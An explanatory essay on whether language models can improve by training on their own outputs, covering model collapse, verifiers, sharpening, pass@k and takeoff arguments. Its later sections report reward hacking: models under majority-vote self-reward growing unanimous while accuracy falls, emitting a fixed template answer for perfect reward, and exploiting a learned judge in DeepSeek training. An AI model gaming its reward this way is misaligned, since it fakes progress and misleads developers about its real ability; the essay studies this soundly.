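Each round multiplies the model's remaining error by 1 − α(t), where α(t) is the outside share in that round. If the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error falls to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 of its starting value, and approaches zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which have a finite sum, the error never drops below half its starting value. An outside signal that fades to zero can therefore still correct the error completely, as long as its shares add up to infinity.

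With no outside signal, this equation leaves Q unchanged. The degeneration comes from finite sampling, as with the bell curve. The paper gives a sufficient condition for the model to converge on the truth under both effects: the shares add up to infinity, and the number of outside examples per round grows without limit.

A training loop degenerates under the assumptions that the model imitates its own outputs, older data is discarded and nothing external decides what to keep. Experiments on model collapse often create these conditions, but few real systems meet them. A developer that carelessly trained on a web full of its own model's text would come closer than most, but the old human text would still be there. Go programs, theorem provers with a proof checker and coding models with trusted tests do not meet the assumptions, even if people write none of their training examples, a point the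 paper also makes. Among methods in use, the closest are loops that use the model's own majority answer as the answer key.

The remaining argument is about evaluators. A system learning Go needs only one fixed test of success, whereas a system improving across every field would also have to improve its tests. If the same model produces the tests, a rising score may show only that its outputs and its tests are becoming more consistent with each other. This is a good reason for caution, but not a theorem. The paper's remedy, "symbolic model synthesis", is also less restrictive than the paper's title suggests, since it includes any neural network that builds and tests explicit structures such as programs.

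### What the data processing inequality permits

A more general argument for pessimism comes from information theory. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures, in bits, how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. The data processing inequality states that if X affects Z only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

If the training data contains no information about some fact, such as the side effects of a new drug, then nothing computed from that data alone will reveal it, including synthetic examples and the models trained on them.

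Self-training can still make a model better at some things. One reason is that a verifier, such as a clinical trial, may have its own access to X, so not all information about X has to pass through Y. The verifier's information is new to the model, though there may be little of it. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, and only about 0.08 bits on average if 1% of attempts pass.

Second, the inequality doesn't account for the computation needed to use information. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* illustrates this with a search for the one marked position in a list. If the list has 1,024 positions, it contains 10 bits of information about which one is marked. Somebody who has checked none of them has 0 of those bits, and somebody who has checked half has 5.5 on average. Checking more positions makes more of the list's information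 usable, even though the list itself stays the same.

In Go, an extreme case, the rules fit on a page and already determine the best move in every position, so AlphaGo Zero added no information to them by learning to play. It used computing power to work out their consequences in a usable form. Much of mathematics and programming is similar, so the inequality leaves plenty of room for self-training there, but it is an obstacle when the missing information has to come from observing the world.

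### The generation-verification gap, defined

To say how much a verifier helps, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the generation-verification gap into a quantity one can measure. Let f be the model that generates answers, g the verifier, and J(f) the average score of f's answers under the true standard. Filtering changes the probability of answer y to question x as follows:

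f_g(y|x) ∝ f(y|x) · w(x, y)

Here w is the weight the verifier's verdict gives an answer, for instance 1 if it accepts and 0 if it rejects. The gap is then

gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f)

The gap is the accuracy gained by filtering. If training copies the filtered answers with an error of at most ε, the next model's accuracy improves by at least the gap minus ε.

Even a perfect verifier produces no gap if all of a model's attempts at each question are of equal quality, so the gap differs a little from the everyday idea of being better at judging than at doing. The gap also varies by task. When Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers to trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point at every size of Qwen-2, a family of open models, although the largest answered 41% correctly. A model that doesn't remember a fact can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, the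 largest Qwen-2 gained 17 points from a starting accuracy of 9%, while the smaller ones gained almost nothing, apparently because they couldn't reliably check a finished grid.

### One round with an imperfect verifier

Suppose a model answers every problem in some set correctly 30% of the time, and its verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier keeps 27 of the 30 right ones and 7 of the 70 wrong ones, so 27 of the 34 kept answers, or about 79%, are correct. A model that imitates the kept answers perfectly is also right about 79% of the time, so the gap between it and the original model is about 49 percentage points.

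The next round depends on what kind of mistakes the verifier makes.

- If its errors are independent each round, it again favours right answers nine to one. The odds go from 27:7 to 243:7, which is about 97% correct.
- If it always gives the same verdict on the same answer, the second round removes nothing. Everything the new model produces has already passed, and accuracy stays at 79%.

Checking each original answer twice, with independent errors, and keeping those that passed both times would also give 97% in one round, without retraining. Retraining just saves the developer from generating and checking so many answers every time. Real verifiers also mostly make the second kind of mistake. A test suite that doesn't cover some case will miss the same bug every time it runs.

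The example also assumes that every problem is equally hard. Suppose instead that the model solves 60 of 100 problems half the time and the other 40 never. Its overall accuracy is still 30%, and the filtered training set is still 79% correct. But the retrained model gets 90% of the first 60 problems right and none of the other 40, so its overall accuracy is 54% rather than 79%. Further rounds with independent errors raise this towards a limit of 60%. On the other 40 problems, every answer the verifier accepts is wrong, and the model learns to repeat it.

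### Self-improvement as sharpening

Some loops improve without any external verifier, which seems harder to reconcile with the data processing inequality. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain this as "sharpening", in which the model already contains better answers than it usually gives and training makes them easier to get out. In their main case, the model scores an answer by the probability it assigns to the whole answer.

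A language model can easily compute that probability for a given answer, but finding the answer with the highest probability may be very hard. For example, a model might begin its reply with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "Yes", it picks evenly among ten explanations, so each complete reply has a probability of 6%. After "No", it gives one explanation 90% of the time, so that reply has a probability of 36%. Choosing the most likely word at each step produces a "Yes" reply, although the most likely complete reply begins with "No". Sampling several replies, keeping the most likely one and training on it would teach the model to say "No" straight away.

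That is an improvement only if "No" is correct. A majority vote on the first word would have sharpened the same model the other way. Huang and colleagues call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it gives the original model's likeliest reply with probability at least 1 − δ. The target depends only on the original model. Where the likeliest reply is wrong, sharpening makes the model reliably wrong, and once the probability has moved to the likeliest replies, further sharpening has no effect.

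They also prove a limit on how cheaply this can happen. For methods that can only sample replies and look up their probabilities, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows in proportion to

C = E[1/π(y*|x)]

where π(y*|x) is the original model's probability of giving its likeliest reply y* to prompt x. If that is 1/2 for half the prompts and 1/10,000 for the rest, C is about 5,000, almost all of it from the hard half. A method that deliberately explores unusual replies can do better when the problems have enough structure in common for lessons to carry over. So the rule that unsolved problems stay unsolved holds for plain filtering and copying, and isn't a law about all learning.

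Both accounts predict that a closed loop should improve for a while and then stall. Song and colleagues saw this in loops they ran on school mathematics problems, where the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models also became less likely to find at least one correct answer in many tries, perhaps because they had been rejecting correct but unusual solutions. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracks the stall by measuring how poorly a small model fitted to one round's data predicts the next round's. In a 15-round run, this measure of novelty reached zero at round 3 and accuracy peaked at round 4. The measure can warn a developer when to stop, but nonsense can also score as novel because the measure captures only how unfamiliar the data is.

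To continue past that point, a loop needs harder problems and a better verifier. Song and colleagues found that the gap widens as the verifier improves if the generator is held fixed, but shrinks as the generator improves if the verifier is held fixed, because the remaining mistakes are harder to spot. When the same model generated and verified answers, models pretrained with more computing power closed a larger share of the distance to perfect accuracy, at least with the more stable checking methods. Yet the larger models stopped improving about as early as the smaller ones. Each new generation of models may therefore gain more from self-training than the last, but in these experiments the extra gain came from pretraining a bigger model, which the loop could not do.

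## Experiments that train models on unchecked outputs

The proofs about collapse are about fitting bell curves and straight lines to data. Researchers have also repeatedly trained language models on their own outputs, usually without checking the quality of those outputs. The models got worse when the outputs replaced the original text. When the original text stayed in the training set, the damage was much smaller, and the synthetic text sometimes helped.

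### The experiment in *Nature*

The experiment that made model collapse famous appeared in *Nature* in July 2024. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) further trained OPT-125m, a small Meta language model with 125 million weights, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the articles, the trained model then generated the next 64 tokens. This produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original, on which they trained the next generation of the model. They ran each experiment five times and published sample outputs up to generation 9.

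They measured the damage in perplexity, which is lower for better models. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely next tokens. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on the Wikipedia text before the extra training and 34 after it. In one version of the experiment, later generations trained on none of the original articles, and the models ended up "losing some performance, from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This probably means perplexity rose from 20 to 28, though that is hard to reconcile with the starting figure of 34. On any reading, the later models still predicted Wikipedia far better than OPT-125m had before the extra training. In the other version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly.

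The deterioration was more obvious in the text itself. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled paragraph about church architecture. The ninth generation continued the same passage with text about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later generations produced more text that the first model would have assigned a high probability, so unusual phrasing was disappearing. They also produced some text that the first model would never have generated, because each generation had learned its predecessor's mistakes.

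Beam search probably made this worse. Shumailov and colleagues used it to generate the text, and it favours common phrasing because it tracks only the few most probable continuations. In similar experiments, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error rose faster when models chose their most probable words more often.

### Keeping the original text

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models with 9 million to 125 million weights from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new set of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or was added to it. When the new stories replaced the previous data, the error on held-out stories rose with every round, and by the eighth a model was writing about "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When they were added to it, the error stayed level or fell. As the linear model predicts, using larger and larger sets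 of purely synthetic stories slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those original stories, so the experiment shows that accumulation keeps models close to the data they started with, whether people or models wrote it. But when Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with a model that generates pictures of faces, the error rose slowly despite accumulation, and details such as glasses stopped appearing.

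In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found the same contrast between replacement and accumulation in much larger models, Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion weights, which they trained to follow instructions. Accumulation makes the pool of data grow every round, but a developer with a fixed budget can train on only a sample of it, so they tested that case too. By the tenth round, only a tenth of the pool is original data. Models trained on fixed-size samples did worse than those trained on the whole pool but better than those trained under replacement, and their error usually levelled off.

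Kazdan and colleagues then varied the amounts of real and synthetic data in a single round. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding roughly a thousand synthetic ones reduced the error. With more real examples, adding synthetic data almost always increased it, and training on real data alone could work better than training on a mixture containing ten times as much real data. They had discarded overlong outputs but hadn't checked the rest for quality, so the results are weak evidence of what good synthetic examples would do.

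### Eight definitions of collapse

Whether these results count as model collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three concern the error on real data: it jumps catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit. Four concern the model's outputs: their variety shrinks towards nothing, whole categories vanish or blur together, rare cases disappear, or the model starts producing things that never occur in the real data. The eighth is a change in how quickly error falls as the dataset grows.

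Researchers can therefore disagree about the same graph. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled over five rounds and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

The experiment with OPT-125m is just as ambiguous. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper shows perplexity rising at first and then settling 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They accept that the strange new text meets one definition of collapse, but deny that the results show unlimited error or the loss of rare content. The second denial seems too generous, because outputs that drift towards what the first model found most likely are what one would expect if rare content were disappearing.

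Schaeffer and colleagues object more broadly that the alarming results depend on the assumption that developers delete their old data. Training sets have instead grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for the third, and developers have become better at filtering them. The researchers therefore expect no catastrophic rise in average error, but they expect models to lose some rare content and can't say how much or how fast.

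Schaeffer is also an author of both accumulation studies, so this is one side's case, but the point about deletion is hard to dispute. The case is weaker for rare content, because the accumulation experiments mostly measure average error, which would barely change if a model forgot a subject that takes up one page in 100,000. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work establishing whether accumulation protects such subjects, and the missing glasses suggest that it may not.

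### Rephrased pages and invented textbooks

Other researchers study whether synthetic text can make pretraining more efficient, which is what developers hope for when they use it in released models. These studies usually run for one round, and a separate model generates the text, so it is not self-generated.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion weights and 200 billion tokens of text. A 7-billion-weight model from the company Mistral supplied two main kinds of synthetic data. It rewrote web pages, either in clear prose or as questions and answers, and it invented textbook chapters from keywords. The results depended heavily on the kind of text and the proportion:

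- Rephrased pages alone were no better than ordinary web text.
- A mixture of one third rephrased pages and two thirds web text reached the same error as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster, at least in large training runs.
- Textbooks alone were clearly worse than web text. A one-third share overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a two-thirds share stayed behind.

The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. For model-written textbooks, it was often below 5% in small training runs and grew with scale. A likely reason for the difference is that rephrasing keeps information from the human-written original, whereas a textbook the model writes from scratch is limited to what the model has learned.

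Part of the speed-up may come from cleaning up bad pages, which developers also do by other means, because Kang and colleagues compared the mixtures with unfiltered web text. A high share of synthetic data also worked less well for larger models. This fits a theoretical result by Dohmatob and colleagues that synthetic data harms larger models more when it differs noticeably from real data.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used a tougher baseline, a carefully filtered web collection called DCLM. They had a model with a billion weights turn web pages into maths problems, tables, lists of frequently asked questions or tutorials. They trained models of about the same size on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Training on DCLM alone gave an average score of 13.77.

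| Format | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Every mixture of synthetic and web text produced better models than the filtered web text alone, but the maths problems were the only synthetic format that did so without web text. The synthetic formats improved factual knowledge and reading comprehension but hurt everyday common sense, which adding web text largely restored. Variety in the synthetic text mattered more than neatness. Qwen 3, one of the generators, followed its instructions perfectly, but 115 of 1,000 outputs began with identical words. SmolLM2 wrote complete solutions only 68% of the time, but its text was more varied and produced better models.

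Both studies also tested whether stronger models write better training data, which matters for the premise that self-generated data keeps improving as models do. Stronger models mostly did not produce better data when the task was rephrasing. Kang and colleagues got better results from a generator with 8 billion weights than from one with 3 billion, but saw no further gain with 70 billion. Niklaus and colleagues found that a billion weights was usually enough. Rewriting a web page is easy, though, and a stronger model might make more difference when writing a hard proof or a long program.

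Rephrasing can also make a small amount of human text more useful for training. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained models with 300 million weights on only 200 million tokens of web text. Adding 32 rephrased versions of each page cut perplexity from about 35 to 30, an improvement that would otherwise have required 1.48 times as much web text. More rephrasing would probably have added little. Splitting each page into pieces and inserting a model's explanation of how each piece leads to the next raised that multiple from 1.48 to 1.80.

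The text came from a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on trillions of tokens, so some of its knowledge may have passed to the small models. Kim and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully explain the gain, partly because synthetic data helped their more capable models more. But the experiment doesn't show that a model could have gotten more out of the same 200 million tokens by itself. The method also falls short of doing without human data, because every rephrased page needs an original.

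### Models that train on one another's outputs

The web contains text from many different models, so a developer that collects it will train partly on its competitors' outputs. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) simulated this with small groups of models. In one experiment, two copies of a 1-billion-weight Llama model trained on the same text from books, then one copy trained on science questions and the other on school mathematics. In each of 15 further generations, both copies trained on a mixture of their original data and the pair's latest outputs.

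The table shows the results after the last generation. Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better. A similarity of 1 would mean that the two models' answers had the same content, as measured by an automatic comparison.

| Synthetic share | Science model's loss on maths (initially 2.0) | Maths model's loss on maths (initially 1.2) | Similarity of answers to science questions (initially 0.73) |
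|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.70 |
| Half | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.88 |
| All | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.86 |

When model outputs made up half of the training data, the science model learned a lot of mathematics without seeing the maths model's private data, and the maths model lost almost nothing. Training on outputs alone badly damaged the maths model. The two models' answers became more alike in both cases.

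The science model got close to the maths model without overtaking it. Vu and colleagues found the same for both subjects and all three pairs of models they tested with a half share. Exchanging outputs spread knowledge that one of the models already had. That could help a developer that has fallen behind to catch up, and might fill gaps in a leader's knowledge, but it is not evidence that a group of models can get beyond what its members have learned from people.

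### Collapse as an objection to fast takeoff

In experiments, severe decline mostly requires discarding the original data, and several studies found large shares of synthetic data useful. Some writers nevertheless treat collapse as a limit on recursive self-improvement. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, for instance, calls it an independent bottleneck that even a minimal share of synthetic data can cause, which is a stronger claim than the experiments support.

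People who expect self-generated data to speed up progress propose training on only a selected part of it. Yang and colleagues make data selection one of the main stages of a self-improving system, and the fictional company in *AI 2027* filters its synthetic data. Experiments that train models on unchecked outputs omit this selection step, which is supposed to produce the improvement.

Most of these experiments are also poorly suited to detecting an improvement. They score a model by how well it predicts text from the original collection, so a model that imitated that text perfectly would get the best possible score. A model that had learned to solve problems more reliably than the people who wrote the text might score worse, because it would assign higher probability to better solutions than those in the text. These experiments therefore can't settle whether training on carefully selected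 outputs could make a model more capable than its human sources.

Collapse could still slow a takeoff that relied on self-generated data. Filtering can only keep what the model produces, so if rare ideas stop appearing, there will be less and less worth keeping. A fast takeoff might also involve many generations in a short time. Daily retraining, as in *AI 2027*, produces about 30 generations a month, whereas none of the language-model experiments described here ran for more than 15. An error too small to notice over 15 generations could become serious over several hundred unless something outside the loop corrected it.

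*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* finds that an external verifier, either a person or a better model, can provide that correction. No better model exists to verify the output of the world's best model, so the correction would have to come from people or an automatic check.

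## Experiments that train models on checked outputs

Training a model on its own outputs has produced large gains in mathematics and programming when a reliable checker verifies the answers first. Researchers disagree about whether this gives the model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. The disagreement matters for takeoff because, if training only adds reliability, pretraining on human text still limits what the model can do.

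### Keeping the answers that turn out right

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion weights. They showed it ten worked examples and had it write out its reasoning on 9,741 common-sense questions, each with five options and a known answer. They kept the reasoning that reached the right answer, trained the original model on it, and used the retrained model to write the next round of reasoning.

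To keep the loop from stalling on questions the model got wrong, Zelikman and colleagues gave it the correct answers as hints, asked for reasoning that led to them, and deleted the hints before training. Accuracy on the common-sense test rose from about 37% with only the worked examples to 72.5%. A model 30 times larger, trained to give answers directly, scored 73.0%. In a separate experiment on addition, GPT-J initially got under 1% of two-digit sums right. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% of sums with up to five digits right.

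The check covered only the final answer, so a solution with bad reasoning could pass if its answer was correct. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tried the hints in preliminary experiments and found that they produced many more solutions with bad reasoning and correct answers. Their method, ReST-EM, dropped the hints and relied on more attempts. Google's PaLM 2 models tried each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems 32 times, and the training set included at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems didn't dominate it.

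Accuracy on new problems rose by about 6 percentage points, and the larger model reached 41.9% after three rounds. A single round with three times as many attempts reached 40.3%, so repeating the loop helped only a little. On programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second round made the model worse on new problems. It kept improving on the training problems, and there were only 2,342 of them, so it was probably overfitting.

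Singh and colleagues also trained one copy of the model on human-written solutions to about 5,000 problems and another copy on the model's own solutions to the same problems, using one solution per problem. The second copy did better, perhaps because the model's own solutions were closer to how it already wrote. This supports the premise that models can make better training data than people give them, although people had still written every problem and supplied the means of checking the answers.

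### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied the idea on a much larger scale. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, took a base model with 671 billion weights and skipped the usual stage of imitating human answers. At each training step the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each, and simple rules scored the attempts. An attempt earned a reward, r, for a correct final answer and for keeping its reasoning and answer in the required format. The algorithm then compared each attempt with the others at the same question:

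A = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

Training makes attempts with a positive A more probable and attempts with a negative A less probable. If all 16 attempts have the right format and 4 have the right answer, each correct attempt gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, it gets about +3.9, so a rare success has a strong influence on the model. Training used about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps.

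The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a number. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised its score to 86.7%, far above the average human competitor. The model's answers also became much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches when one failed. This stage of training did not include worked solutions that demonstrated these behaviors.

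People still supplied a great deal:

- The base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code.
- The questions included 26,000 mathematics problems with reference answers, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, some of them generated by machine.
- There were also 17,000 programming-contest problems and 8,000 bugs from real software projects, with tests to check the solutions.

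Guo and colleagues add that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero may therefore have learned a little from stronger models without anyone intending it.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in the same answer and followed instructions badly, so the company brought back human data for the released version, DeepSeek-R1. A copy of the base model trained first on a few thousand readable examples, which people had helped to edit, scored 71.7% on a test of following instructions, compared with 46.6% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But it scored only 59.0% on the AIME, which Guo and colleagues attributed to the small number of examples. Further training brought the final model to 79.8%, barely above DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so the human examples had added almost nothing to its mathematics.

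### A proof checker in place of a grader

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training because it had no reliable way to grade them. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof avoids this problem by writing proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every logical step. A proof that passes is correct, so no person has to grade it.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof learned. Its 3-billion-weight network was first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then trained to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs. A language model translated roughly a million problems written in ordinary language into 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these with a search procedure like the one in AlphaGo Zero, and the network learned from the proofs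 and disproofs that Lean accepted.

Many of the translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm to training. If a translation turns "every even number" into "every number", the result is a different statement, but AlphaProof can still practise on it, by disproving it if it is false. Errors would matter more in the test problems, so experts translated those by hand.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together reached a silver-medal score, although the computation took days and human contestants have hours. The main training run had used about 80,000 days of processing on Google's AI chips. For the most difficult problems, AlphaProof also trained on variations of the problem it was trying to solve. This method solved about 15%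 more of the problems in two test collections than a long search alone.

Lean does all the grading, but the supply of problems still began with a million from elsewhere. Lean also can't check whether a theorem is interesting, which matters more in research than in a competition.

### What pass@k measures

The dispute over new ability turns on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

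1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Allowing a large number of attempts, k, therefore reveals abilities that would rarely show up in an ordinary test.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 80 problems and no chance of solving another 20. Its pass@1 is 4% and its pass@256 is almost 80%. After reinforcement learning, it solves 60 of the 100 problems 90% of the time and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1 rises to 54%, while its pass@256 falls to 60%. The model is now far more useful, but it can solve 20 fewer problems.

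Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared open models with 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning on checkable problems in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Over one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

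The base models' success is hard to attribute to lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely got right, and for 24 of the problems they found at least one solution with valid reasoning. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

Coverage plausibly falls because the model learns mostly from problems it can already solve. If it has a 1% chance of solving a problem and makes eight attempts during training, it will fail all eight 92% of the time and learn nothing from that problem. Meanwhile, its successes on easier problems make it favour the methods that worked there. Yue and colleagues found that 32 training attempts per problem instead of 8 improved coverage slightly, but the base model still solved more problems when both models were allowed many attempts.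 By contrast, distillation from a stronger model raised pass@k throughout the range they tested.

### Evidence that training can add ability

Other experiments came out differently. Singh and colleagues had found that the larger PaLM 2 model was better after ReST-EM at every number of attempts they tried, with the biggest lead at one attempt. AlphaProof is a stronger counterexample. By the end of training it could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 steps of search, and according to Hubert and colleagues, earlier versions couldn't match that even with far more steps. Guided search isn't quite the same test as repeated independent attempts, but the result is hard to explain as greater reliability alone. AlphaProof also had 80 million problems to learn from, whereas one of the main comparisons by Yue and colleagues used 2,000.

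Making a model more reliable on short steps can enable it to complete long tasks. If a model gets each step of a ten-step proof right 10% of the time, its chance of completing the proof is one in ten billion, too low to overcome with any realistic number of attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, that chance rises to about 35%. The model can then write a proof that was previously out of reach, without having learned any new kind of step. Pass@k on short problems would not show this gain.

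One result favours the view that the base model matters most. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained seven open models on their own majority answers and measured how long each lasted before the rewards became almost entirely wrong. This measure predicted fairly well how much each model would gain from training with correct answer keys, and models that lasted longer gained more. The sample is small and covers only three model families, but the result suggests that much of the difference between a successful training run and a disappointing one exists before training starts.

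Checked outputs can contain knowledge that was in no human text, such as a new theorem. Hubert and colleagues point to agents related to AlphaZero that found more efficient ways to sort lists and multiply matrices. In subjects with a good checker, therefore, human knowledge doesn't limit the data that models can make, however one interprets pass@k results. Such discoveries don't show which stage of training supplied the ability, because a base model might also find a new theorem given enough attempts.

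Yue and colleagues have good evidence about the training methods they tested, though mostly on modest problem sets and modestly sized models. They present the limitation they found as a shortcoming of current methods that better exploration or longer training might fix, rather than as a law. Their result matters to the argument about takeoff because scores can rise while the range of problems a model can solve shrinks, which would leave the model less to learn from in the next round.

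### Majority votes as an answer key

Outside checkers exist for only some subjects, so researchers have tried letting the model reward itself. The simplest way is to have it answer each question several times and treat the most common answer as correct. He and colleagues worked out what this does to the share of attempts, p, that give the majority answer. A full update would change it to

p′ = mp / (mp + 1 − p)

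where m, which is greater than 1, measures how strongly training favours rewarded answers. With m = 3, a majority answer that starts at 40% rises to 67%, 86% and then 95%. Real updates go only part of the way, but in the same direction. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula, so this is another case of sharpening.

He and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training with majority votes worked as well as training with the real answers, and sometimes better. Then the votes became more unanimous while accuracy fell. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing the task better. The researchers tried five kinds of self-generated reward and many settings. Nearly all the runs eventually deteriorated, and the most stable lasted about 1,000 steps.

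The methods failed in different ways. With majority voting, performance declined gradually. Rewarding answers to which the model assigned high probability made them too short, because every extra word lowers the probability of the whole answer. Rewarding low uncertainty about each word led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) cites a more blatant case from Kumar and colleagues (2025), whose models learned to ignore the question and give a fixed template answer, which earned a perfect reward because all the copies agreed.

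Wrong majority answers seem to drive the decline. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares training on all majority answers with training on only the correct ones. Training on only the correct answers kept performance stable, while training on all of them made the votes less accurate each round until performance fell sharply. Someone has to know the right answers to remove the wrong ones, so this method still needs an outside checker.

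But wrong votes can't fully explain the collapse. He and colleagues also trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was nearly always wrong, and its scores on two mathematics competitions still rose. Early gains may come largely from learning to present answers in the expected form, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In repeated 600-step runs, training on 32 randomly chosen problems never caused a collapse, while training on 512 always did.

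*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers a reason why more problems make things worse. Some changes to a model, such as a preference for a particular number, affect its answers to every question. The vote on each problem can reinforce such a preference, so its influence grows with the number of problems, while what the model learns about any one problem is reinforced only by that problem. More data averages out errors in an ordinary training run, but here it helps the model converge on a single error.

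Self-judgement works better when checking is much easier than answering, a difference known as the generation-verification gap. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The puzzle is an especially favourable case because anyone can check a solution with a calculator. The model wrote a solution and then separately checked the arithmetic. Around step 200 of training, its judgements became less accurate as it began to exploit its own checking, but they recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. For a version of the model already trained to follow instructions, that rate rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

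The same concern kept DeepSeek from using a learned judge for reasoning. It did use one to make DeepSeek-R1 more helpful, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because with longer training the model learned to exploit the judge. Chen, Wang and Qu see a similar pattern in the research they surveyed, where self-improvement is strongest with formal checkers and weakest when a model relies on its own assessment.

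### Collapse despite an outside checker

A sound checker doesn't guarantee steady progress either. Lin trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion weights on programming problems, using a grader that ran the code and gave a reward of 1 or 0. In one 200-step run, with the same problems and grader throughout, the larger model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% within about 50 steps but had fallen close to zero by the end.

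That was a single run, chosen to show the shape of the curve. Lin's main experiments used ten runs of 20 steps, each starting where the last had finished, and repeated the whole sequence five times. The final success rate averaged 4.9% for the smaller model and 11.8% for the larger one. The larger model averaged 20.7% with the algorithm that DeepSeek used, which scores each attempt relative to the others. The individual runs still ended about 17 percentage points below their peaks.

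Lin thinks the model first strengthens useful habits from pretraining, then comes to rely on a narrow set of patterns that happen to earn rewards, losing its more general skill at writing code. A standard penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model didn't help. Three successive 50-step runs with the penalty all ended at 10% or lower, while the runs without it ended at 6%, 75% and 22%.

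DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and finished near its best performance, so collapse is avoidable. It was a far larger model and trained on tens of thousands of problems, while Lin describes using 50 per run, and we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

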